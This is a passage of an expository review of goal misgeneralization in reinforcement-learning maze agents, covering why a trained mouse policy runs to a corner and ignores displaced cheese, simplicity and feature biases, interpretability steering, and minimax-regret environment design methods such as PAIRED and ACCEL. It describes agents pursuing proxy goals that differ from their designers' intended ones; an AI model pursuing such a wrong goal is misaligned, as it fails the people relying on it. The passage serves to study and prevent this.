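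It is uncertain how far this carries over to real training. The theorem assumes that no episode can do better than the best expected return from its starting state. That holds in a maze without chance events, but fails in a game where luck can give a bad policy a higher return. For policies that are not optimal, such as corner-seeking, the formula also needs a technical condition that must be checked case by case. The starting distribution φ can delay or prevent a switch. Most importantly, the link remains unproved for real networks, which learn by *gradient descent*, repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction that most improves the reward.

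### Three stages in an empty grid

Elliott and colleagues therefore looked for the predicted pattern in real networks. Their simplified cheese maze has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate regret exactly. They estimated λ by taking a trained network, randomly disturbing its parameters and measuring how much the regret rose. For 25 networks trained with α at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, the average estimates were:

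| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts. All three stages appeared in 23 of the 25 runs. Regret and λ did not follow a straight-line relationship across the stages, which suggests that λ is not just another measure of regret. λ also drifted down during the third stage while the mouse's behavior hardly changed. The researchers interpret this drift as the network finding simpler ways to carry out the same policy.

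To see what the timing depends on, they trained 14 or 15 networks at each of twelve combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and discount factor (0.97 to 0.99). The first stage always came early. With a discount factor closer to 1, wasted steps reduce the return less, so the mouse gains less by giving up its random walk up and to the left, and it did take longer to reach the second stage. At a discount factor of 0.99 and an α of 0.6 or 0.7, it skipped that stage and began going straight for the cheese.

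The effect of α on the first transition is harder to square with the theory. Elliott and colleagues expect a higher α to make leaving the first stage more worthwhile. But their best fit for the number of training steps between the first and second stages is:

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

In this fit, raising α by 0.1 *delays* the transition by about 69 steps. Levels with the cheese in random places may pull the network in several directions at once, which would slow gradient descent but not a learner that considers every setting together.

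Every α in these experiments was also far above the levels at which ordinary training fails in the walled mazes. The results are good evidence that simple policies appear first, but weaker evidence that a preference for simplicity keeps a mouse in the corner when α is 1%.

When α is zero, both policies have zero regret, and only λ can separate them. We can't read the answer from the table, because λ depends on which levels it is measured on. If the cheese is always in the corner, the parameters that control the mouse's response to displaced cheese can vary without increasing regret, which should lower the λ of the cheese-seeking policy. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when the mouse started seeking the cheese, even though both policies were already perfect on those levels. But the estimates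 varied too much within and between runs to show which policy is simpler on them.

### Some features are easier to learn

In the 2022 diamond-and-line maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow diamond over a red line. This seems to support the second explanation. A network might learn color more easily than shape because each pixel has a color, while recognizing a shape requires combining several pixels.

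*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this evidence. The game shrinks each image before the network receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The mouse often chose the gem when it could not have seen the line.

They built a cleaner version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colors and no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the *random seed*, which determines the network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of the tests as a full preference.

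Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as agents had in 2022, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. All the agents went through the same procedure, so whether they followed color or shape depended only on the random seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to how computers store images. The network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either one. If it relies on red, it barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. If it relies on green, it detects both objects and goes to the line, which has the familiar shape. The apparent preference for shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of color channel.

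They checked this by replacing the textured backgrounds, whose colors were uneven across the channels, with plain black. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between the lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape too.

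Another result doesn't fit at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. Since the agents had no other channel to rely on, they should have preferred a yellow line, which looks the same as the red line in that channel, to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

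A random seed can also occasionally produce an unusual preference. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only ten agents would probably not see such a case.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied a feature's prominence in Cheese on a Dish by changing the number of map layers that show the dish. With one layer each for cheese and dish, the two goals are symmetric, because swapping the layers would change nothing in levels where the cheese and dish share a square. Ordinary training was fairly robust with this setup, even when few levels separated the goals. Adding layers for the dish made the mouse much more likely to pursue the dish.

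A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network scores each square by adding up one weight for every layer that marks it, and is trained to give a score of 1 to a square with both the cheese and the dish. Six layers mark the dish and one marks the cheese. Gradient descent changes all seven weights by the same amount, because all seven layers mark the same square. If the weights start at zero, each ends at 1/7. When the cheese and dish are then placed on different squares, the dish scores 6/7 and the cheese 1/7. With only one dish layer, both would score 1/2, and a few training levels that separate the two could be enough to make the cheese score higher.

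In this toy network, the two goals are equally complex in the sense that λ measures, because each imposes two conditions on the weights. Responding only to the cheese requires a cheese weight of 1 and dish weights that add up to 0, while responding only to the dish requires a cheese weight of 0 and dish weights that add up to 1. Simplicity therefore doesn't explain why the dish wins. The extra layers only change where gradient descent ends up.

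### What earlier training leaves behind

A reply to the 2022 blog post suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how much room each goal takes up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* is the largest test of how training history shapes goals. It covers 298 agents, made up of the 108 described earlier and 190 that trained in more varied sequences, with a second, worthless object in some mazes. One score per object predicts nearly 90% of an agent's held-out choices, so the scores are a reasonable summary of what the agent pursues.

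The researchers measured how much an agent values a feature, such as being red, by averaging the scores of all objects that share it. Among agents trained on one object, shape generally counted for more than color, the reverse of the 2022 result. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. But no feature was preferred in every case. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things.

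Agents trained on two objects in succession kept valuing features of the first one. When the objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more strongly, and its presence greatly reduced how much value the second object's other feature gained.

To explain these patterns, the researchers propose *latent policy gradients*, which replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features form another list, φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of how strongly the features affect learning and each other. If this is the only object present, the agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v).

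Training on the object raises v until it reaches a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ (tau) allows for the fact that agents don't pursue their goals perfectly. If there is no second object in the maze, the result is:

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This formula is a *projection*. It moves w by the shortest route to a point where the trained object has value 1/τ.

Suppose there are two features, red and cross, again with invented numbers. Red has strength 1, cross has strength 2, neither affects the other, and 1/τ is 5. The agent starts with w = (0, 0) and trains on a red cross, so φ = (1, 1). Then Sᵀφ = (1, 2), whose squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The red cross starts with a value of 0, so the fraction in brackets is 5/5 = 1, and w becomes (1, 2). Multiplying by the strengths again gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4. Cross is twice as strong but gets four times the value because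 its strength affects both how far its entry in w moves and how much that entry adds to the value.

Now add a third feature, diamond, also with strength 2, and continue training on a red diamond. This object already has a value of 1 because it is red, so it needs only 4 more. The bracket is 4/5, which adds 0.8 to the value of red and 3.2 to that of diamond. The possible histories compare as follows:

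| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

All three patterns appear in the third row. Cross keeps its value, red gains, and diamond ends up lower than if the agent had trained on it alone. In the last row, reversing the order reverses the preference between the shapes. If the second object had been a blue diamond, it would have started with no value, and the order would have made no difference. Likewise, the real agents showed strong order effects only when the objects shared a feature. The researchers note the similarity to a classic model of animal conditioning by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the food.

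The formula also reproduces the toy calculation for the dish, which again gets 6/7 of the value if the squared strengths of dish and cheese are 6 and 1. The fitted values of S also explain the difference between red crosses and red diamonds. The squared strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, so red has less influence than the cross but more than the diamond.

How much does history add to the predictions? The researchers compared their method with simpler versions, using a measure of the distance between predicted and observed choices (the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction):

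| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so early training matters. Leaving out only the training order makes little difference when the model is fitted to all agents. Order can therefore change the outcome in particular cases, but it explains a small part of the overall variation. A designer would mostly need to know which objects the agent trained on and how strong their features are.

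The study used one seed per agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some individual preferences would change if the agents were retrained. The large number of training sequences partly makes up for this, because many of them are symmetrical. The study also used only one type of network and one training algorithm, so its ranking of features may not hold for other systems.

### One network can pursue both goals

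In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained and found that it pursued both goals. Each explanation so far has treated the mouse as ending up with only one of them. In that network's training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

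In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used only three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The choice between the goals therefore depends partly on the layout. Among mazes with equally long walks to the cheese, the mouse was more likely to go there if the cheese was close in a straight line, even with walls in between. Seeing cheese nearby seems to make the mouse pursue it.

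About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they copied the channels' activity from one maze into another. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse, with partial success, by changing one of the 32,768 values at that point in the network. Actually moving the cheese worked better, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

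They could also adjust the two goals separately. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that difference made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there, and the two adjustments worked together without interfering. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

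In CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh and colleagues found no sign that the network represented the coin. The training levels may explain the difference. The coin was always in the same place, but this mouse needed some way to locate cheese that could be anywhere within a 25-square region. In training, it would have been enough to head for the region and then for any cheese nearby. A policy that did this would behave much as Mini and colleagues observed once the cheese could be anywhere.

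### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The corner maze can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because each one would lead the policy to favor the corner. Moving up and to the left is simple, doesn't require the network to recognize cheese, and appears early in training. A better test would make the simpler goal harder to see or introduce it later, and none of these studies did that.

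Simplicity can't explain why a policy learns one of two equally simple goals. Finding a yellow line through the red channel should be about as complex as finding it through the green one, so the random seed can determine which the policy learns. This is compatible with the theory of Elliott and colleagues, which allows several regions to share the probability. The dish is harder to explain by simplicity, because extra layers changed the mouse's goal without making the dish simpler in any obvious way. This suggests that gradient descent has biases that can't be found by counting suitable settings.

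Real networks also differ from the idealized learner in that the order of training episodes can affect what they learn. The idealized learner scores each setting by its average over all the episodes, so shuffling them would change nothing. It can pass through stages as the data accumulate, but it cannot prefer crosses to diamonds merely because the crosses came first, as real networks sometimes do. But the predictive model did almost as well when it ignored order, so a theory without order effects may still be a fair approximation for many agents.

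A network with several goals is compatible with all three explanations. The mouse in the second stage of the empty grid heads for the top left but takes the cheese if it is on the way. Latent policy gradients likewise gives several features some value at once. If policies often work like this, a designer needs to know which goals the network has learned and which one it will follow in a given maze.

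None of these methods can yet predict which goal a policy will learn from a description of the training levels alone. Elliott and colleagues need a trained network to estimate λ. Latent policy gradients needs the behavior of other agents to estimate how strong each feature is, and it predicts choices between objects, not between an object and a place such as the corner.

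## Does choosing levels by regret solve the problem in theory?

Even if nobody can predict which goal a network will learn, a designer may be able to choose a training objective that a corner-seeking mouse fails to meet. A training objective summarizes a policy's returns across levels in one number. Ordinary training uses the average, but other summaries are possible.

### Three summaries of the same returns

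Suppose the training mix contains three kinds of maze, and cheese is worth 1 however long the mouse takes to reach it:

| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese unreachable | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mix | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | | |
| Cheese-seeking policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner-seeking policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

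The averages differ by only 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce either mouse. The lowest return doesn't separate the two, since neither mouse can reach cheese behind walls. The highest regret does. The cheese-seeking mouse has zero regret even when the cheese is unreachable, because no policy could do better there, while the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 when the cheese is outside the corner. Its highest regret would still be 1 even if only one maze in a billion had cheese outside the corner.

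Dennis and colleagues match these summaries to old rules for deciding when the probabilities are unknown. Averaging with equal weights follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximizing the lowest return is Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule, and minimizing the highest regret is Leonard Savage's *minimax regret*.

They also prove that, in a finite environment, almost any sensible ranking of policies is equivalent to ranking them by average return, as long as the mix of levels may depend on the policy. A ranking is sensible if it never prefers a policy whose best result is worse than another policy's worst result, and if it treats policies that always earn the same fixed return as equal. Choosing an objective therefore amounts to deciding how the mix of levels should depend on what the policy does, whereas in ordinary training the mix doesn't depend on the policy.

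### The guarantee for low worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an objective called *minimax expected regret*. For each policy, we find the mix of levels that gives it the highest average regret. We then look for the policy whose highest average regret is lowest:

min over π of [max over Λ of G_R(π; Λ)]

Their second theorem concerns any policy that comes within ε of this minimum. In every deployment distribution over the same set of levels, its average return is within ε of the best possible. The proof is short:

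1. The deployment distribution is one of the mixes in the maximum. The policy's average regret in deployment is therefore no higher than its highest average regret.
2. Because the mouse sees the level, a single policy can act optimally in every level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero.
3. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε in any mix, including the deployment distribution.
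4. When the mouse sees the level, average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return. The shortfall in deployment is therefore at most ε.

This bound does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training or deployment. With ordinary training, a tolerance of 0.02 allowed a corner-seeking mouse to lose 0.9 in deployment when one training maze in a hundred was distinguishing. A mouse within 0.02 of the minimax expected regret loses at most 0.02 on any mix of levels. A mix may consist of a single level, so the limit also applies to each maze separately. If cheese is worth 1 however long the mouse takes, this mouse must reach it at least 98% of the time in every maze where it can be reached.

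But the same ε is much harder to achieve under this objective. A 13-by-13 grid has more than 10^50 possible wall layouts, and a mouse that always fails in just one solvable maze has a worst-case regret of 1, the same as a mouse that runs to the corner in all of them. The theorem describes how a policy with low worst-case regret behaves but doesn't provide a way to find one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy's average return is within ε of the best in every possible mix, then its worst-case regret is at most ε, so it is within ε of the minimax expected regret. A mouse that can cope with every shift must therefore have a policy that meets this objective. Other training methods may also find such a policy, and a designer who knows which mazes the mouse will face needs only a policy that does well in those.

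In practice, a procedure called the *adversary* has to search for the levels where regret is high. Training against one is a form of *unsupervised environment design*. An imperfect adversary may find only a mix of levels whose average regret is within δ of the highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the policy is within ε of the best possible against this adversary, its shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ. With ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.05, for example, the mouse loses at most 0.07.

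The sum is the same when the agent and the adversary choose simultaneously and neither could gain more than its tolerance, ε or δ, by changing only its own choice. This is an approximate *Nash equilibrium*. An exact equilibrium always exists in a finite environment but may not exist in an infinite one.

However, a small δ is a strong assumption. If the mouse always runs to the corner and the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it finds zero regret even though the maximum regret is 1, so δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

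### Why maximizing the lowest return fails

A policy's lowest return across levels can be computed without knowing the best possible return in each level, which regret requires. But if even one maze has unreachable cheese, every policy's lowest return is zero, so all policies tie, including one that never moves.

Less extreme levels cause the same problem. If the best possible return in the hardest level is 0.3, a policy that earns 0.3 there gains nothing under this objective by earning more than 0.3 elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal under this objective and still earn, in each easier level, the lowest return possible without falling below the best return in the hardest level. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two levels. The first policy earns 0 in both levels, while the second earns 100 in one level and −1 in the other. Maximin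 chooses the first because its worst return is 0 instead of −1. Minimax regret chooses the second because its highest regret is 1 instead of 100.

Removing the unsolvable mazes would help in some cases. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 128 steps, a mouse that takes a shortest path to reachable cheese always earns at least 0.88. If every maze were solvable, a maximin policy would therefore have to earn at least 0.88 in every maze, which rules out a mouse that ignores displaced cheese. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single maze with cheese 50 steps away would lower that minimum to less than 0.006, making the requirement almost meaningless. In more complicated tasks, it may also be hard to tell which levels are solvable.

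Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this objective by having the adversary look for levels with low return. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels from the generator that always puts the cheese in the corner. The mice did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, so they weren't the capable mice with the wrong goal that the theorem allows. The researchers suspect that the adversary kept choosing levels where the mouse never earned a reward, which left the mouse nothing to learn from.

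A parallel result holds for systems that learn from a fixed set of examples. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, consider test data that contain the same kinds of examples as the training data but in different proportions. They show that minimizing the worst-case regret guarantees low regret for all such proportions under suitable conditions, and that minimizing the worst-case loss gives no such guarantee.

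### What the guarantee depends on

The proof of the second theorem never uses the proxy goal. It applies equally to a mouse that seeks the corner, one that walks in circles whenever the cheese has moved, and one that gets lost. The protection therefore comes entirely from searching every level with a correct reward, not from any special way of detecting a wrong goal.

If every available level has the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has zero regret in all of them and meets the objective perfectly. If the reward function mistakenly rewards reaching an empty corner, the theorem guarantees a mouse that collects that reward. The theorem also covers only deployment levels in the set that the adversary searches, so it does not apply to a maze with trapdoors if the designer's levels cannot contain any.

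The proof also needs the mouse to see the level, because its second and fourth steps depend on this.

### When the mouse cannot see the level

Hiding the level does little harm if one policy can succeed in every solvable level anyway. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret then selects such a policy, provided the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of returns among successes or among failures. Under that condition, a policy that succeeds in every solvable level has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap.

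Maximizing the average return does not have this property, even with perfect optimization. In their example, one reliable policy earns 75 in each of five levels, and five unreliable policies each average 80. Each unreliable policy could do this by earning 100 in four levels and nothing in the fifth, with a different failing level for each policy. Maximizing the average selects an unreliable policy, and changing how often each level appears doesn't help, because at least one of the unreliable policies will always average 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy, which is never more than 25 below the best possible return in a level. A mouse that could see which level it was in would not face this choice, because it could earn 100 in every level.

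The guarantee fails when two levels look the same but require opposite actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses T-shaped mazes as an example. The cheese is at the end of the left or the right branch, and the mouse can't see which. The correct branch is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the mouse goes left with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) when the cheese is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. The larger of these is at least 1, and it equals 1 when p = 1/2.

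No policy can avoid this regret, so it is irreducible. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives an exact formula for a choice between two actions. For each action, we work out how much the mouse would lose on average by always taking it, compared with taking the better action in each level. The irreducible regret is the smaller of these two losses. If the cheese is on the left with probability q, then:

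irreducible regret = min{2q, 2(1 − q)}

This is 0.2 for q = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 1 at q = 0.5. It is zero only when one action is certain to be at least as good as the other. An adversary that seeks high regret will therefore use both T-mazes equally often.

The training levels can also include ordinary mazes, in which the mouse can see the cheese and earns at most 0.9 for reaching it. A mouse that guesses in the T-mazes and runs to the corner everywhere else has a regret of 1 in the T-mazes and at most 0.9 in the others. No policy can have a maximum regret below 1, so this one meets the minimax regret objective exactly. The adversary has no reason to choose an ordinary maze, and training on T-mazes can continue forever without teaching the mouse anything. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this problem *regret stagnation*.

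Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to hidden levels by adding a term g to the bound:

shortfall in deployment ≤ ε + g

Here g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. If deployment consists of the two T-mazes in equal shares, both quantities are 1, so g is zero and the original bound holds. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, the irreducible regret is zero, so g is 1. The mouse can lose at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the bound guarantees nothing there, even though the mouse could have learned to find the cheese.

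*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* also demonstrates stagnation in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Pulling the correct lever earned 1 and pulling a wrong one earned −1. In some levels, the agent could see which lever was correct. In the others, the correct lever was hidden and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. An agent that guesses at random in a hidden level has an average regret of about 19.7, while the highest possible regret in a visible level is 2. Choosing levels by regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels, and the agent did not learn to pull the correct lever even when it was visible.

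### Refining the objective

To fix this, they propose to keep what the policy has learned on the highest-regret levels and then apply minimax regret again to the rest. For the mouse, this would work as follows:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it. Here these are the T-mazes.
2. Fix the policy's behavior for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it acts in those levels.
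3. Remove those levels and minimize the worst-case regret on the others, changing the policy only where its behavior is not yet fixed.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the policy can still change its behavior in them. The adversary can now choose mazes where the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.9, and training can reduce this regret to zero.

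The researchers call the result a *Bayesian level-perfect* minimax regret policy. They prove that repeating the procedure never raises worst-case regret, either overall or on the remaining levels, and leaves regret unchanged on the levels already used. In the lever game, their algorithm learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible and did as well as guessing allows when it was hidden.

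The refinement helps less in a level that the agent cannot tell apart from earlier ones before it has to act. If a third maze looks like a T-maze until after the fork, the mouse must still guess at the fork, even if another choice would suit the third maze better. The procedure also requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur in which levels, and in the worst case it needs as many rounds as there are levels. The researchers chose their experiments to show stagnation, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

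Giving the agent more information can remove the regret instead. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose each action from the current state alone, so they cannot use past observations to work out which environment they are in. Finding the best single policy of this kind for a set of environments is *NP-hard*, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. In the paper's benchmarks, preparing two policies and choosing between them once the environment was known often reduced the worst-case regret to nearly zero. For the T-mazes, one policy for each branch would remove it entirely.

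### Can training reach such a policy?

Most guarantees for regret-based training assume that training has already reached an equilibrium. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states that the agent can solve every solvable level if the agent and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium and the rewards meet the conditions of Dennis and colleagues.

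*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that training is unlikely to reach this equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues assume the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, but in practice training adjusts neural network parameters. When both the agent and the adversary are networks, neither has a simple optimization problem, and existing theory gives no general guarantee that their training will converge.

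Monette and colleagues make the adversary's problem simpler. Instead of building levels with a network, their adversary assigns a probability yᵢ to each level in a fixed, finite set. It maximizes the average regret plus a bonus for spreading the probabilities out:

Σ yᵢ × regretᵢ + k × H(y), where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

The bonus gives the adversary a single best response to each policy. The adversary also learns much faster than the agent, so it can keep up as the policy changes.

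The weight k determines how closely this objective resembles minimax regret. Without other constraints, the adversary's best response gives each level a probability proportional to exp(regret/k). Suppose a corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in one of 100 levels, a maze with displaced cheese, and no regret in the other 99. With k = 0.1, the adversary chooses that maze 99.6% of the time. With k = 1, it chooses the maze only 2.7% of the time, not much more than in ordinary training.

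Monette and colleagues prove that their method will at some point produce a policy that is nearly *stationary*, meaning that small changes to its parameters would hardly improve the objective. This may not be the last policy in the run. The number of training steps can grow with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance may take sixteen times as many steps. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policy always gives every action some minimum probability.

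A nearly stationary policy need not have low regret, so this result does not establish what Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem requires. A mouse that almost always runs to the corner rarely reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so a small change to its parameters may barely change its return. Its policy can therefore be nearly stationary even though its regret is close to 1.

The theorem also covers only a fixed set of levels. If mazes with displaced cheese are rare, the set may contain none, and a corner-seeking mouse would then have no regret on any level in it. The practical version of Monette and colleagues' method can replace low-scoring levels with new ones during training, which makes it more likely to eventually include a maze with displaced cheese. However, the convergence proof does not cover this version.

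## How well do existing regret-based methods work?

The guarantee for minimax expected regret assumes an adversary that finds the mazes in which a corner-seeking mouse fails. A real adversary can search only some of the possible mazes. It also has to estimate regret, because in most tasks nobody knows the best possible return.

### Building levels with a second agent

Dennis and colleagues introduced the first algorithm of this kind, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It trains three networks. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants, here the mouse. The *antagonist* is a second mouse that plays the same mazes. The adversary builds each maze one object at a time, starting with the mouse's square and the goal and then adding walls. Both mice attempt the maze several times, and the adversary receives this reward:

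estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to decrease it. If walls surround the cheese, neither mouse gets it and the adversary gets no reward. Faster solutions get more reward, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore start simple and become harder as the protagonist improves. In two difficult hand-designed mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization never did.

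PAIRED could still fail to detect a wrong goal. Suppose both mice run to the corner and the adversary always puts the cheese there. If the adversary moved the cheese, both mice would miss it, and the estimated regret would still be zero. The antagonist would gain nothing by learning to seek cheese while the cheese stayed in the corner. No network can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist has the wrong goal. The proof by Dennis and colleagues excludes this case by also requiring that the antagonist and the adversary cannot gain by changing together. Without that condition, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which doesn't rule out a wrong goal if the antagonist runs to the corner too.

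The adversary is also hard to train because it places many objects before it receives any reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that, in a racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

### Keeping and editing difficult levels

Jiang and colleagues replaced the adversary network with a list of levels, called a *buffer*, and a rule for choosing from it. Their algorithm is a robust version of an earlier one, *prioritized level replay*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it with a buffer of 4,096 mazes, and each round of training took one of two forms:

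- In about two rounds out of three, the algorithm generates 256 fresh mazes from the training mix, runs the mouse in them and estimates its regret in each. The buffer keeps the mazes with the highest regret. The policy does not change.
- In the remaining rounds, the algorithm draws 256 mazes from the buffer, trains the mouse on them and updates their regret estimates.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of drawing a particular maze from the buffer as:

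P = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C

P_S favors mazes with high estimated regret, and P_C favors mazes that the mouse has not played for a long time, because their regret estimates may be out of date. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ (rho) to 0.1, so estimated regret mattered more than the time since a maze was last played.

Jiang and colleagues give a reason not to train on the fresh mazes. They prove that if a share p of the training comes from the buffer and the rest from random levels, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. If p is one half and returns lie between 0 and 1, this allows a regret of 1, the largest possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. The gap disappears when all the training comes from the buffer.

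A buffer can only replay levels the generator has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds an editing step. Its algorithm, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), makes small random changes to the levels it has just used for training, tests the agent on the edited levels and keeps those with high regret. This relies on similar levels having similar regret. In the maze experiments, levels began as empty rooms, and the edits added or removed walls and moved the goal. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the trained agents solved nearly all of the hand-designed test mazes, compared with under 80% for robust replay.

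### Two ways to estimate regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined robust replay and ACCEL with two estimates of regret:

estimated regret = best return so far in this maze − current average return

exact regret = best possible return in this maze − current average return

The second is exact only in its first term, because the current average comes from a limited number of attempts. For the cheese mazes, the best possible return came from computing shortest paths. For Keys and Chests, it came from comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the keys and open the chests. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative called FARR, which trains a separate policy to solve each level. This takes so much computation that a designer with limited compute can evaluate only a few levels well.

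The best return so far is easy to record, but estimating regret from it can fail to reveal a wrong goal. If a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its best return there is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, just as it would be if the cheese were unreachable. A single lucky success raises the regret estimate to nearly 1, and it stays high until the mouse learns to reach the cheese reliably.

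### What happened in the gridworlds

With one exception, the adversary trained the mouse on distinguishing levels much more often than their share α of the training mix would imply. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of algorithm and regret estimate produced cheese-seeking mice at α = 1%, where domain randomization produced corner-seeking ones. Some combinations also worked at lower shares. Robust replay with estimated regret was the least reliable, while ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable and worked in all three gridworlds at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

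At that lowest share, a run of 200 million training steps produces only about 16 fresh mazes with displaced cheese. ACCEL's edits in these runs changed the walls and the mouse's starting square but never moved the cheese. The mouse therefore trained on many wall layouts with displaced cheese in at most about 16 squares, and still did well when the cheese was placed randomly. ACCEL's search explains how a few useful mazes became many, but the network must also have generalized from a few cheese positions to the rest.

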